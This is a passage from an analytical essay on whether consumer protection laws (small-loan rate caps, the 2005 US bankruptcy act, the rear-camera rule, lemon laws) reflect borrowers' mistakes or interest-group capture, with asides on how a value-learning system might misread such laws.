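The Foundation could not control people who needed its reputation less. Clarence Hodson, who ran one of the largest chains of loan offices, promoted his own bills under the name of the Legal Reform Bureau, and in 1927 the bureau's agent in Wisconsin falsely claimed to represent the Foundation. Roy Bergengren, who organised credit unions for the department-store owner Edward Filene, had public goodwill of his own. He called the Foundation "the 42 percent foundation" and repeatedly broke his agreement to submit his bills for its review.

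This evidence shows that the Foundation controlled when and where the lenders campaigned, but not that it controlled what the law contained. The parties had already set the rate by bargaining, and the 1919 agreement gave them equal say over any significant change to the bill. The lenders also acted independently. In 1923 they helped defeat an Illinois bill to allow credit unions, which would have offered workers cheaper loans. The Foundation objected and urged the trade association to withdraw its opposition. Both groups supported the small loan law, but the Foundation cared about borrowers while the association was protecting its market, so they disagreed about allowing a cheaper competitor.

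### Which states passed the law

Between 1914 and 1943, 34 states passed a version of the law. Carruthers, Guinnane and Lee tried to explain the timing by modeling each state's chance of passing the law in a given year, using data on 48 states from 1906 to 1930.

More urban states tended to pass the law sooner, as the Foundation would have expected, since it thought abusive lending was mainly an urban problem. States where large firms produced more of the manufacturing output did too, although this estimate is imprecise. Large employers often supported the law because lenders preyed on their workers and claimed part of the workers' wages. In Missouri in 1927, railway unions, the state labour federation and a lawyer for the railroads all worked for the bill.

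States with larger state-chartered banks were somewhat slower to pass the Uniform Small Loan Law. Carruthers and colleagues found no direct evidence that these banks lobbied, but suggest the banks may have wanted to keep usury laws that helped them compete for household savings. The law's open opponents were mostly unlicensed lenders. Leon Henderson, who ran the Russell Sage Foundation's campaign in the late 1920s, was sure they had spent "a big bundle of money" against the bill in Kansas. Other opponents were ordinary citizens shocked by the interest rate the law allowed, and farmers who feared that rate would apply to their bank loans.

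Whether a state passed the law did not clearly depend on which party governed it, how many other Progressive reforms it had passed, how many of its people were immigrants or black, or how many businesses were failing. There is some sign that a state became less likely to pass the law after similar states had done so, perhaps because opponents had noticed and organised.

The model has no measure of how strong the licensed lenders were in each state, so it cannot show whether they got the law passed. When Carruthers and colleagues allowed for unmeasured differences between states, the effects of cities and banks were no longer statistically significant, and the apparent influence of one state on another disappeared. The Foundation's staff visited 55 percent of the adopting states in the year the law passed, but they chose to go where they expected to win, so Carruthers and colleagues could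 not estimate the effect of this lobbying.

The law's direct effect on borrowing was modest. At the end of 1932, borrowers owed about $258 million on loans made under it, compared with $1.7 billion in all short-term cash loans to households. But the federal Truth in Lending Act of 1968 adopted central provisions of the law, along with the idea that regulation should make lenders state their terms clearly instead of suppressing the loans.

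### Protecting the same borrower with opposite rules

Supporters of the old caps and supporters of the small loan law both said they were protecting poor borrowers, the first group from high interest and the second from the caps. States often had both rules at once. In a state with an 8 percent cap, a lender who charged a shopkeeper 12 percent on $1,000 broke the law, while a licensed lender could legally charge a factory worker 42 percent on $100.

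The 42 percent limit was a compromise between Ham and the lenders, and the nineteenth-century caps rose and fell with market rates and with the rules on who could vote. Neither was based on a study of borrowers' mistakes. A value learner that treated each legal limit as the point where borrowing becomes a mistake would have to conclude that borrowing at 12 percent was a mistake for the shopkeeper but borrowing at 42 percent was sound for the worker.

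The ban on fees is better evidence. It addressed a specific mistake that borrowers made, which was to misjudge the cost of a loan when the lender split it into several charges. The lenders had wanted to keep their fees, so their influence does not explain the ban. The Foundation wanted the ban, and Ham had long been convinced that lenders used fees to cheat their customers. He could have been wrong about how many borrowers they deceived, but the Foundation had no money at stake either way.

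The woman in the earlier example, who pays $60 to borrow $400 for two weeks, is paying a yearly interest rate of about 390 percent. She may not realise this, because she sees a $60 fee rather than a rate. If the lender had to state the yearly rate, we could see whether she still wanted the loan, which we could not learn if a cap made the loan illegal.

### The proposed 10 percent cap on credit cards

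American politicians are now debating a much lower cap than the Foundation's. In January 2026 President Donald Trump called for credit card companies to charge no more than 10 percent interest from 20 January, but the date passed without a cap (Higham 2026, *Credit card cap*). The average rate on card accounts that incurred interest was 22.36 percent, and Americans owed almost $1.3 trillion on their cards.

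A cap on credit card interest rates has supporters in both parties. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, Trump said he would work with them on a cap, according to Sweet (2026) in *Trump vows to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates*. Elizabeth Warren, who is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, supports one, as does the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Hawley and Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill for a 10 percent cap that would also stop card companies from replacing the lost interest with fees. It would expire in 2031, and a petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, *Tell Congress*, asks for a permanent cap instead.

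Banks and card companies oppose the cap, saying it would force them to cancel the cards of poorer and riskier customers or cut rewards. Republican leaders in the outgoing Congress made little effort to pass it. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also opposed it in *A 10% Cap On Credit Card Rates Will Exacerbate Affordability Issues* (2026).

Banks have an obvious interest in saying that risky borrowers would lose their cards, but the Russell Sage Foundation made the same argument about low caps, and Benmelech and Moskowitz found that small borrowers did lose credit under them. How many people would lose their cards under a 10 percent cap depends on lenders' current costs. Sweet cites researchers who estimated that a cap would save Americans about $100 billion a year in interest and that the card industry would still make a profit, though it might offer smaller rewards. Even if the industry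 remained profitable overall, lenders could still drop customers on whom they would lose money.

None of the cap's prominent supporters is a business that would gain from it, so it does not resemble the nineteenth-century caps as Benmelech and Moskowitz explain them. But its supporters mostly do not claim that cardholders are making a mistake. Trump complains that card companies have "ripped off" their customers, and the petition describes families who charge groceries, medical bills and car repairs to a card. Many of those families may know the rate and have no cheaper way to pay.

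## The 2005 US bankruptcy law: consumer protection in name

Lenders care about how much interest they may charge and how much they can collect from borrowers who fall behind. In the United States, the amount they can collect depends heavily on bankruptcy law. A person who files for bankruptcy asks a federal court to cancel debts or to supervise a plan for repaying part of them. In 2005 Congress passed the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act, which made filing harder and more expensive. Lenders had campaigned for the change for about eight years.

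### What the Act changed

Most consumers file under one of two chapters of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, they give up any property that the law does not exempt, and the court cancels most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep their property but repay what they can from future income, usually over three to five years. Before the Act, they could choose between the two almost freely.

The Act's sponsors called its means test "the heart of the bill", according to *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2020). The test compares a filer's income over the previous six months with the state median for a family of the same size. If the filer earns more than the median and has more than about $100 to $167 a month left after allowed expenses, the court presumes that a Chapter 7 filing is an abuse. The filer can then generally use only Chapter 13,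 which the Act also made stricter by requiring filers to pay all their disposable income for five years.

The Act also made bankruptcy more expensive for everyone. Lawyers became liable for errors in their clients' paperwork and raised their fees. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that court fees for Chapter 7 rose from $209 to $299, partly because of a later budget law. Gross and colleagues put the average total cost of a Chapter 7 filing at $868 before the Act and $1,309 after it.

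Finally, debtors now had to get credit counselling within the 180 days before filing and take a personal finance class before the court would cancel their debts.

Only the courses address mistakes that debtors may have made. The counselling requirement is meant to help people who file without understanding their alternatives, and the finance class is meant to help people who have managed money badly. The means test is for debtors who could repay but would rather not. They may be cheating their lenders, but they are not acting against their own interests, so the test is not evidence of a choice mistake. The higher costs target neither group, because they deter a person with cancer as much as a person who overspent on holidays.

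### The lenders' campaign

In *Regulating Bankruptcy*, Dickerson (2006) traces the Act to a commission that Congress set up in 1994 to review the bankruptcy code. Filings had risen from about 288,000 in 1980 to 1.35 million in 1997, and lenders lobbied the commission to recommend a means test. The commission declined, but four of its nine members dissented. The lenders then turned to Congress, where a House bill based largely on the dissent attracted 185 co-sponsors. A lawyer working for a creditors' lobby reportedly drafted the text that became the framework for later bills.

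Supporters of the bill said that bankruptcies cost every American family up to $400 a year, because businesses raised their prices to cover unpaid debts. The president of the research firm behind the figure later conceded that he had calculated it from a rough estimate of the country's consumer debt. Members of Congress nevertheless repeated it, sometimes as $500 or $600. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, said the lenders needed such a number because few politicians would openly vote to squeeze struggling families to benefit large lenders. She said a promise of $400 to every family gave the politicians "plenty of political cover".

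The people with most to lose from the bill did not organise, and Dickerson's explanation resembles an extreme case of Olson's theory. Nobody can identify next year's bankrupts, and people at risk usually underestimate it. They end up in debt for very different reasons, many are ashamed of it, and they have no money for a campaign. Almost all bankruptcy professors at the major law schools opposed the bill, as did the national organisation of bankruptcy judges, but they had little influence.

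An early version of the bill passed the Senate by 97 votes to 1 and the House by 306 to 118 in 1998. President Bill Clinton refused to sign another in 2000, and a later one failed because of a dispute over the debts of anti-abortion protesters. Democracy Now! reported at the time that House Republican leaders refused to consider amendments on the floor when the bill passed in April 2005. These amendments would have made lenders limit their fees and disclose more to borrowers.

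The lenders gave generously to members of Congress throughout. Nunez and Rosenthal (2004), in *Bankruptcy "Reform" in Congress*, estimated from votes on earlier versions of the bill that interest-group pressure, as measured by campaign contributions, changed roughly 15 votes in the House. That was too few to decide the 1998 vote, since the bill would still have passed by 291 to 133 if 15 supporters had switched sides.

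But Nunez and Rosenthal also found that most of the contributions seemed to be aimed at keeping the bill on the agenda, so the number of changed votes understates their effect. Most bills die because nobody in Congress makes time for them, and this one came back year after year. Legislators' ideology also affected how they voted. Senators' votes were also affected by their states' homestead exemptions, which let bankrupt people keep some or all of the value of their homes.

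### What capture leaves out

Dickerson opposed the bill, but she argues that it is too simple to say that the credit card industry bought it. If it had, the bill should have passed quickly and served the industry narrowly. Instead it took most of a decade, and Congress added several provisions that cost lenders money:

- Child support and alimony came ahead of other debts, and courts could not count child support that a debtor received as income available for lenders.
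- The means test ignored Social Security payments, and debtors could keep up to $1 million in individual retirement accounts.
- Disabled veterans could escape much of the means test if they had run up their debts mainly while on active duty.

The means test became weaker between 1997 and 2005, and card company executives said privately that the final Act was not the one they had lobbied for.

Dickerson also thinks that many legislators sincerely believed in the bill's principle that people should make sacrifices to pay what they owe. The bill always had support from both parties. One of her examples is James Moran, a liberal Democrat who campaigned for a higher minimum wage but described easy bankruptcy as a moral failure. She accepts that lenders' money may have influenced these views, and nobody can know how Moran would have voted without it.

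Her evidence counts against the idea that a single industry dictated the law, but it is less of a problem for the later interest-group theories of Peltzman and Becker, in which a politician never gives one group everything it wants. The concessions went mostly to people with organisations or public sympathy behind them, such as retirees, whose lobby, AARP, backed the protection for pensions. People who would lose their jobs or fall ill in 2006 had no organisation and got much less. This is roughly what we would expect if politicians give extra weight to organised groups.

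Like Yandle's Baptists, legislators who believed that people should repay their debts had reason to vote for the Act whether or not debtors were making mistakes. So even without any lobbying, the Act's passage would be weak evidence about what was good for debtors.

### Fewer bankruptcies at every income

Debtors rushed to file before the new rules took effect on 17 October 2005. More than 400,000 households filed in the last week, about 13 times the usual number. To separate this rush from the lasting effect, Gross and colleagues projected the earlier trend in filings forward and compared it with actual filings. They estimate that the Act cut the bankruptcy rate by about half, and that by the end of 2007 it had reduced total filings by roughly one million, even counting the rush.

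If the means test had worked as intended, the missing filers would have been mainly people with high incomes, and the average income of the remaining filers would have fallen. Gross and colleagues found no such fall, either in the median income of filers' postcodes, which is a crude measure, or in the incomes that filers declared to the courts in 2001 and 2008.

One possible reason is that debtors could get around the test. Someone who expected to enter a five-year plan could work less in the six months before filing. Each $1 cut from her monthly earnings would cost her $6 before filing but save her $60 in repayments over the plan's 60 months. The higher costs may also have kept poorer debtors from filing, offsetting any effect of the test on richer ones.

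There may have been few abusers to catch. Dickerson reports that supporters of the Act thought at least 10 percent of bankrupts could afford to repay something, while opponents cited two studies that put the share at 3 to 4 percent. Even on the supporters' figure, up to 90 percent of filers were not abusing the system, and the Act made bankruptcy more expensive for them too.

### Whether card borrowers paid less

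Supporters of the Act predicted that lenders would recover more of their money and pass the savings on to borrowers. Richard Posner, by then a federal judge, argued that interest rates should fall. Critics replied that the card companies would keep the savings.

Simkovic (2009), in *The Effect of BAPCPA on Credit Card Industry Profits and Prices*, sided with the critics after comparing industry averages before and after the Act. Card lenders' losses fell from 4.64 percent of loans in 2005 to 3.48 percent in 2006 and 3.95 percent in 2007. He estimated that the drop saved lenders up to $8.6 billion in 2006. Yet between April 2005 and December 2007 the average rate on a standard card rose from 17.7 to 19.1 percent, while the yield on five-year government bonds fell from 3.9 to 3.5 percent. Late fees rose by 5 percent and over-limit fees by 17 percent. The industry's annual profits were 25 percent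 higher in 2007 than in 2005.

Simkovic's explanation is that card companies hardly compete on price. The ten largest had 87 percent of the market in 2005, up from 56 percent ten years earlier. Only a customer's existing lender can see when she starts to struggle to pay, so it is risky for a rival to offer her a better deal. Cards also have so many different fees and rates that customers find them hard to compare.

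Gross and colleagues reached a different result by comparing borrowers with different credit scores. Borrowers with scores above the median had less than a 0.3 percent chance of going bankrupt within a year, so the Act could hardly lower their risk. Among subprime borrowers, those with scores of 620 or less, the chance fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points. If lenders passed on their savings, the rates they offered subprime borrowers should have fallen relative to everyone else's.

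Lenders apparently passed much of their saving from the 2005 Act on to borrowers through lower credit card interest rates. In about 380,000 card offers mailed to a sample of households between 2004 and 2007, the interest rate fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each one-point fall in bankruptcy risk. Gross and colleagues calculated that perfectly competitive lenders would have cut rates by 0.8 to 1.13 points. Rates for different groups of borrowers had moved together before April 2005 and began to separate as soon as the Act passed. Annual fees and late fees did not change with bankruptcy risk.

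Both studies can be right about what they measured. Suppose the rate for safe borrowers rises from 12 to 14 percent, while the rate for risky borrowers rises from 18 to 18.5 percent. Simkovic's method would show an increase, because the average rate went up. Gross and colleagues' method would show a fall of 1.5 points for risky borrowers, because their rate would have reached 20 percent if it had risen by the same 2 points as the rate for safe borrowers.

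The second method better isolates the Act's effect, because many other things were pushing card rates up. The Federal Reserve was raising short-term interest rates when the Act passed, and a comparison with five-year bonds does not fully capture that. Penalty fees had also been rising for years. Simkovic did not formally control for the state of the economy because he had at most eight quarters of data after the Act.

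But comparing groups has its own weakness, since it cannot detect effects that were the same for all borrowers. If the Act had helped lenders raise everyone's rates equally, Gross and colleagues would have missed it. They also studied the rates that lenders offered to new customers, which lenders can raise later.

On their estimates, the typical subprime borrower was offered interest rates 1.26 to 1.58 percentage points lower than without the Act, which would save $25 to $32 a year on a balance of $2,000. Borrowers with scores above the median could not have saved more than about $5, even if the Act had eliminated their risk of bankruptcy. The families who always paid their bills, whom supporters had promised to help, gained the least on their cards. These savings are all far below $400, although the $400 was also supposed to include lower prices in shops.

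### What uninsured patients lost

Subprime borrowers got most of the reduction in interest rates, but they were also the most likely to need bankruptcy. To find out how much protection they lost, Gross and colleagues followed the credit reports of people aged 25 to 64 who were hospitalized in California without health insurance. They left out pregnancies and anyone hospitalized in the previous three years, so that most of the admissions would be unexpected.

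| Two years after an uninsured hospital stay | Stay in 2003–2004 | Stay from October 2005 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra debt in collection because of the stay | about $6,700 | about $6,900 |
| Increase in the chance of bankruptcy because of the stay | 1.49 points | 0.43 points |

Uninsured patients had about as much unpaid debt after the Act as before, but a hospital stay was about 70 percent less likely to lead to bankruptcy. The change was small for insured patients, who had much less unpaid debt. The drop came in the months when the Act took effect, and Gross and colleagues found no sign that patients were borrowing more instead.

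Hospital stays cause only a small share of all bankruptcies, so these results may not apply to people who lose a job or get divorced. But Dickerson found that both sides in Congress agreed that people with catastrophic medical bills deserved to have their debts cancelled, so the Act failed many of these people by its supporters' standard.

The Act made credit slightly cheaper for many consumers but reduced protection for a few, so whether consumers gained overall depends on how one weighs the two effects. Gross and colleagues cite a model by the economist Kurt Mitman in which the Act makes the average household better off by 0.12 percent of its lifetime consumption and households that go bankrupt worse off by 0.4 percent. Mitman left out medical bills and other sudden expenses, and acknowledged that including them could turn the average gain into a loss.

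### Whether the compulsory courses helped

Congress intended the counselling to help people make an informed choice about bankruptcy and its alternatives. GAO's *Bankruptcy Reform* (2007) reviewed the first year or so of both courses. Each usually cost about $50, with some fees waived, and nearly nine in ten people took the counselling by telephone or online. The counsellors generally covered what the law required, and GAO found little sign that they steered people into unsuitable repayment plans.

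The counselling appears to have changed few decisions. Only about 2 to 3 percent of clients entered a repayment plan with a counselling agency. Most clients had seen a lawyer before the session, and many had urgent problems such as losing their homes. Providers told GAO that many clients saw the session as an administrative obstacle.

No agency recorded how many people decided against bankruptcy after the counselling. In roughly the first half of 2006, agencies issued about 381,000 certificates and courts received about 263,000 petitions. The difference of about 118,000 is not a reliable count of people who changed their minds, because a married couple filing together needed two certificates and people could wait up to 180 days before using one.

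Most of the people GAO interviewed thought more highly of the personal finance class. Officials who run Chapter 13 plans said that debtors who took a similar class were more likely to finish their repayments. They had no proof that the class was the reason, because more determined debtors may have been more likely to attend. GAO found no measurements of whether people managed their money better after taking the new class.

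The counselling is still a rough test of whether people were filing for bankruptcy by mistake, because they did not know about repayment plans. If many were, explaining the plans should have led more than 2 or 3 percent to choose one. The result suggests that few filers were making this mistake, although an earlier explanation might have changed more minds.

The more common mistake may have been not filing. Gross and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate by the economist Michelle White that 15 percent of American households would have gained financially from bankruptcy, at a time when just over 1 percent filed each year. Some households that would have gained may have chosen not to file out of shame or a sense of duty, which would not be a mistake. But if many did not know that bankruptcy would help them, the 2005 law made it harder for them to correct the error.

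According to Dickerson, legislators on both sides agreed that most consumers could not understand the information card companies gave them, which may have led some to borrow unwisely. A law designed mainly to protect consumers would have addressed this problem first, but House leaders blocked the amendments on disclosure and fees.

A bankruptcy judge in Texas wrote in 2005 that calling the law a consumer protection act was "the grossest of misnomers". He was right about its main provisions, which restrict what debtors can do. Lenders wanted the law for their own reasons, but it did make credit somewhat cheaper for risky borrowers. The phrase "consumer protection" in the title does not show that Congress meant to protect consumers, because sponsors can call a bill whatever they like, and these sponsors needed votes from colleagues who did not want to be seen helping card companies.

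## Laws passed over industry opposition, and advocacy groups as interests

Lenders campaigned successfully for the 2005 bankruptcy law, but carmakers have failed to stop laws they opposed. Between 1982 and 1994, every American state gave buyers the right to return a chronically defective new car, despite carmakers' opposition. Carmakers also opposed a 2014 federal rule that required rear-view cameras in all new cars. Capture theory has trouble explaining laws that passed over industry opposition. A value learner that discounted every consumer protection law because of industry lobbying would discard some good evidence. An industry's opposition to a law rules out the most obvious selfish explanation for it, although other groups may still have profited.

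### Sunstein's and Peltzman's objections to Stigler

From 2009 to 2012 Cass Sunstein ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In an essay in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he calls Stigler's claim that industries generally acquire their own regulation "false, even a kind of fairy tale". He lists seven of the thousands of regulations he had some part in, including rules that made airlines pay more to passengers bumped from full flights, set standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, limited greenhouse gases from power plants and required rear-view cameras. He writes that in most of these cases the people being regulated opposed the rule, and that officials issued it because they thought it would do more good than harm.

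Sunstein finds it hard to argue that an industry's support was either necessary or sufficient for any of these rules. He accepts that industries make threats and promises to officials, but says they mostly do so to stop regulation. He also accepts that Stigler noticed something real, and finds capture a plausible explanation for occupational licensing and city bans on Uber.

Sunstein's experience is mainly of federal agencies, which since 1981 have had to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules. A state legislature that licenses barbers faces no such federal review, so Sunstein and Stigler may both be right about the laws they knew best. Sunstein is also judging his own motives and those of his colleagues, and few officials would describe themselves as captured.

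The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in the same collection, offers examples closer to what Stigler had in mind. Established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", even though both laws made it more expensive to enter the industry, which should have suited them. Carpenter also objects to Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from who gains. Suppose a regulator has reviewed 40 drugs from an old company and none from a new one. Even a neutral regulator will be surer of the old company's next drug and may approve it sooner, which gives the company an advantage it never asked for. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this explanation fits the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) better than capture does. Showing that incumbents gained from a law is therefore much weaker evidence of capture than showing that they asked for it.

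Peltzman concedes that industries often resist new regulation. They fought the labour laws of the 1930s and the health, safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. He says they also resisted the consumer reforms of the early twentieth century, although some distillers had lobbied for the food law of 1906. He thinks capture theory is better at explaining what happens after a law passes, when the industry has to deal with the new agency and gains a large say in what it does. In a later essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, he gives the example of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. Congress meant them to make banks safer, but they were so expensive to comply with that many small banks disappeared.

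An industry's opposition does not prove that a law would hurt it. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight transport. Truckers and their union predictably lobbied against the plan, but the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did not lobby for it. Peltzman attributes this to firms' reluctance to start again after spending years learning to work within the existing rules. Some firms may therefore fight a consumer protection law that would do them little harm.

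Sunstein thinks researchers should ask why regulators believe their rules are a good idea. He uses the term epistemic capture for cases where nobody has threatened or rewarded the regulators, but their beliefs are incomplete or false. They may have heard mainly from an industry, or from journalists, campaigners or academics. They also find it easier to believe what they want to believe.

An agency writing a rule on two-week loans might take most of its evidence from debt counsellors. Its staff would then meet borrowers who paid fees for months but hardly any who repaid on time, and could sincerely conclude that the loans are nearly always a mistake. A value learner that checked only for campaign contributions would not detect this skew in the evidence.

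### The rear-view camera rule

In 2002 a father reversing his SUV into his driveway ran over and killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen. Congress responded with the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007*, which became law on 28 February 2008. Sunstein's essay misdates it to 2012. The Act gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a standard to improve drivers' view behind them, using mirrors, sensors, cameras or other means. The Senate passed it unanimously, and eight consumer and safety groups praised its passage in a joint statement, Consumer Reports' *Passage of child auto safety measure praised* (2008).

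The carmakers' main lobbying group opposed the backup camera requirement as too expensive, according to *Government Wants Delay of Backup Camera Requirement* (2011). The group's members included the three big Detroit firms, Toyota and Volkswagen. It argued that buyers should decide whether to pay for a camera, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported.

The department missed its deadline. It sent a draft to OIRA in November 2011, and the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the draft sat there for a year and a half, out of public view. Several groups and two parents sued over the delay in September 2013. The department issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the day before an appeals court was due to hear the case.

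The delay could reflect the carmakers' influence, but officials also had good reasons for doubt. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, recalls that they worried about the high cost, the small number of lives saved and the quality of the evidence, which came from drivers in artificial tests. At a 2009 meeting, he had encouraged the department to look seriously at cameras, over the objections of some of his staff.

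*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), by NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, gives the final estimates. Reversing vehicles killed about 267 Americans a year, 31 percent of them under five. NHTSA expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one, in about 2054. But it expected carmakers to fit cameras to 73 percent of new vehicles by 2018 even without the rule, so the rule itself would save only 13 to 15 lives a year. The rule would cost $546 million to $620 million a year; Sunstein's figure of over $600 million is at the top of that range. NHTSA put the benefits it could express in money at $265 million to $396 million.

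On NHTSA's main estimate, the costs exceeded these benefits by $202 million to $281 million. Americans buy about 17 million new vehicles a year. The 27 percent without cameras would be about 4.6 million, so the gap is roughly $44 to $61 for each of them. The rule is worth its cost if the benefits NHTSA left out are worth at least that much over the vehicle's life. These include easier parking and avoiding the particular horror of killing one's own child. NHTSA said they mattered but did not try to value them, which Sunstein criticises.

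He argues that cameras are experience goods, meaning products whose value people discover only by using them. If so, many buyers who declined a camera made a mistake. In a 2019 online survey, he asked 403 Americans how much they would have to be paid to buy a car without one. About 56 percent wanted at least $300. Fewer than 6 percent would accept $50 or less, and almost none of them had a camera in their own car.

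The survey supports his argument but probably overstates it. People usually demand more to give up something than they would have paid to get it, and drivers who like cameras are more likely to have bought one. It would be more convincing to ask drivers what they would pay for a camera, lend them one for a month and then ask again.

The rule is weaker evidence than the survey that car buyers misjudged the value of cameras. Congress wrote the Act to prevent deaths, especially of small children and disabled people, and would have had reason to pass it even if every buyer had valued cameras correctly. A buyer can correctly judge what a camera is worth to her and still care too little about other people's children.

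### Lemon laws

If a manufacturer cannot fix a new car with reasonable effort, state lemon laws entitle the buyer to a replacement or a full refund. Shaffer and Ostas (2001), in *Exploring the Political Economy of Consumer Legislation*, asked why all fifty states passed these laws within twelve years. They found reasonable economic arguments for and against the laws, and concluded that the laws resulted most directly from an alliance of consumer advocates and car dealers against the manufacturers.

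Car dealers stood to gain from lemon laws, even though the laws look like a defeat for the whole car industry. Dealers have to face angry customers over cars they did not build, and lemon laws make the manufacturer pay for the refund. Dealers also had experience getting laws passed. Crane (2023) writes that since the 1950s they had obtained state laws regulating how manufacturers sell cars, supposedly to prevent exploitation. Consumer advocates and dealers thus resemble Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that the losers were large companies that could afford to fight.

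Lemon laws are poor evidence that car buyers were choosing badly. According to *Lemon Laws*, an article in a Washington University law journal, all but one manufacturer's standard warranty restricted what a buyer could claim, so even a buyer who understood the warranty perfectly could hardly have found a better one. The laws changed the terms available to buyers, much as an interest-rate cap can help a farmer whose town has only one lender.

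The early lemon laws may not have helped buyers much. Nowicki used a 1985 survey to compare about 9,500 new car buyers who had lemon-law rights with about 9,500 who did not. In both groups, one in eleven had a major problem that the manufacturer failed to fix in a reasonable time. Of those who took a dispute to arbitration, only one in five were satisfied. The comparison could miss part of the laws' benefit, because some were very new and manufacturers may have responded by improving their service everywhere.

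Peltzman's point about what happens after a law passes also applies here. Talesh (2015) notes that consumers' warranty rights now depend on using dispute systems outside the courts, some of them run by private organisations. A manufacturer that failed to stop a lemon law could still influence how easily customers used it.

### How unorganised consumers can win

Olson's theory implies that consumers should nearly always lose these fights. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why they sometimes win. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few firms would pay and millions of people would each gain a little, a law usually needs a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause without waiting for the beneficiaries to organise. The entrepreneur may do the work for votes, fame or simply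 a better law, so nobody has to collect 11 cents from every buyer to fund it.

Scandals make it much easier to pass laws over industry opposition, since they give newspapers a reason to cover an issue and make it risky for legislators to side with the industry. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had this effect on car safety in the 1960s, and Congress soon required seat belts in new cars. Cameron Gulbransen's death had a similar effect forty years later.

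In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull argued that being small and well organised can also be a handicap, because the public and officials suspect such groups of serving themselves. A policy needs to look legitimate, and support from a group that speaks for many people can help it do so. Weak interests can therefore win by joining coalitions with officials or businesses that need their approval. Dealers could support lemon laws without looking greedy because consumer advocates wanted the same laws, and small lenders had earlier needed the Russell Sage Foundation's support for a similar reason.

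In *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008), Steven Croley argued that the procedures of federal agencies give officials some independence from legislators and lobbyists, so that those who want to serve the public can do so. An agency usually has to publish a draft rule, accept comments from anyone, explain its decision and defend it in court. These steps also make it easier for a small group to influence an agency. A few organisations and two parents could put pressure on the Department of Transportation with one lawsuit.

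Organised groups can use the same procedures to exaggerate public support. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA before Sunstein, describes one case in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. In 2014 the comedian John Oliver criticised a proposed internet rule on television, and the agency received almost 80,000 nearly identical comments, compared with 3,000 the week before. It later adopted a stricter rule. Many commenters may have cared about the issue, but their letters contained little information about how the rule would affect them.

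Consumers can also win because another group profits when they do. Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, notes that insurers save money when there are fewer accidents and that lawyers earn money from lawsuits. He suggests using such groups deliberately. For example, a government that cannot pass a carbon tax could subsidise clean-energy firms until they are strong enough to lobby for one. Wansley thinks this is justified when the resulting law is good. When such groups are involved, an industry's defeat may show only that a different interest group was stronger.

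### What advocates gain from consumer laws

In 1971 the editor of an advertising magazine attacked a new rule that required cars to buzz until the driver fastened the seat belt. He complained that "professional consumerists" were forcing people to wear seat belts when three-quarters of them had chosen not to. *Mobilizing Consumers* (Ron-El 2022), a study of the American consumer movement based on its archives, treats his complaint as typical of the period, when business writers said that the advocates had appointed themselves and did not represent ordinary consumers.

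Ron-El found that the consumer movement grew mainly from the top down. In the 1960s the federal government adopted consumer protection and anti-poverty policies that gave advocates money, organisational resources and political standing. National groups formed a consumer lobby in Washington and then helped organise people locally. The movement declined in the 1980s, after it lost much of its public support and its political backers lost power.

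Officials had decided that consumers needed protection and then supported organisations that asked for more of it. The movement's complaints could still be true, but its later demands and the policies of the 1960s are not independent evidence of what consumers wanted. A value learner that counted both would count some of the same judgment twice.

Advocacy groups still gain from new laws, because victories help them attract donors and members. This gives them a reason to exaggerate both the problem and their part in solving it. Public Citizen's *Eliminating cars' blind spots to save lives* credits the group's "tireless fight" with preventing hundreds of deaths. By NHTSA's estimate, the camera rule would take about 14 years to prevent 200 deaths, even if every vehicle already met it. The claim is more plausible if the campaign also led carmakers to install cameras before they had to, which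 NHTSA thought possible.

Foundations that pay for campaigns usually have no financial stake in the outcome, but their staff want to show that the grants achieved something. This could lead them to prefer problems that a law can visibly solve. A foundation that spent ten years funding a campaign for a loan cap would find it awkward to publish a study showing that borrowers had been better off without one.

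Trial lawyers have the most direct financial interest. Lemon laws can make the manufacturer pay the buyer's legal fees, so every lawsuit is potential income for a lawyer. In California, buyers filed nearly 15,000 lemon-law cases in 2022 and more than 22,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Critics Say Lawmakers Watered Down California’s ‘Lemon Law’ After Secret Negotiations* (2024). The state then passed a bill changing its procedures for these cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed General Motors and the trial lawyers' association as the bill's two sponsors.

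Both sponsors had reasons to want a deal, even though they seem like natural opponents. Lawyers were tired of waiting for crowded courts. General Motors had one lemon-law case for every 78 vehicles it sold in the state between 2018 and 2021, compared with one for every 2,029 Toyotas, according to figures from consumer groups in CalMatters (2024). The California Assembly Judiciary Committee noted that Toyota and Volkswagen opposed the bill as too friendly to trial lawyers. Consumer groups also opposed it because they thought it weakened buyers' rights.

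Advocates also cite the consumer groups' opposition when answering their critics. They argue that the groups would have supported the bill if they were a front for trial lawyers. *GM's sneak attack on California's auto lemon law*, a Capitol Weekly opinion piece on the advocates' side, describes the lawyers' association as largely indifferent to the lemon law and complains that the sponsors wrote the bill without consulting non-profit groups.

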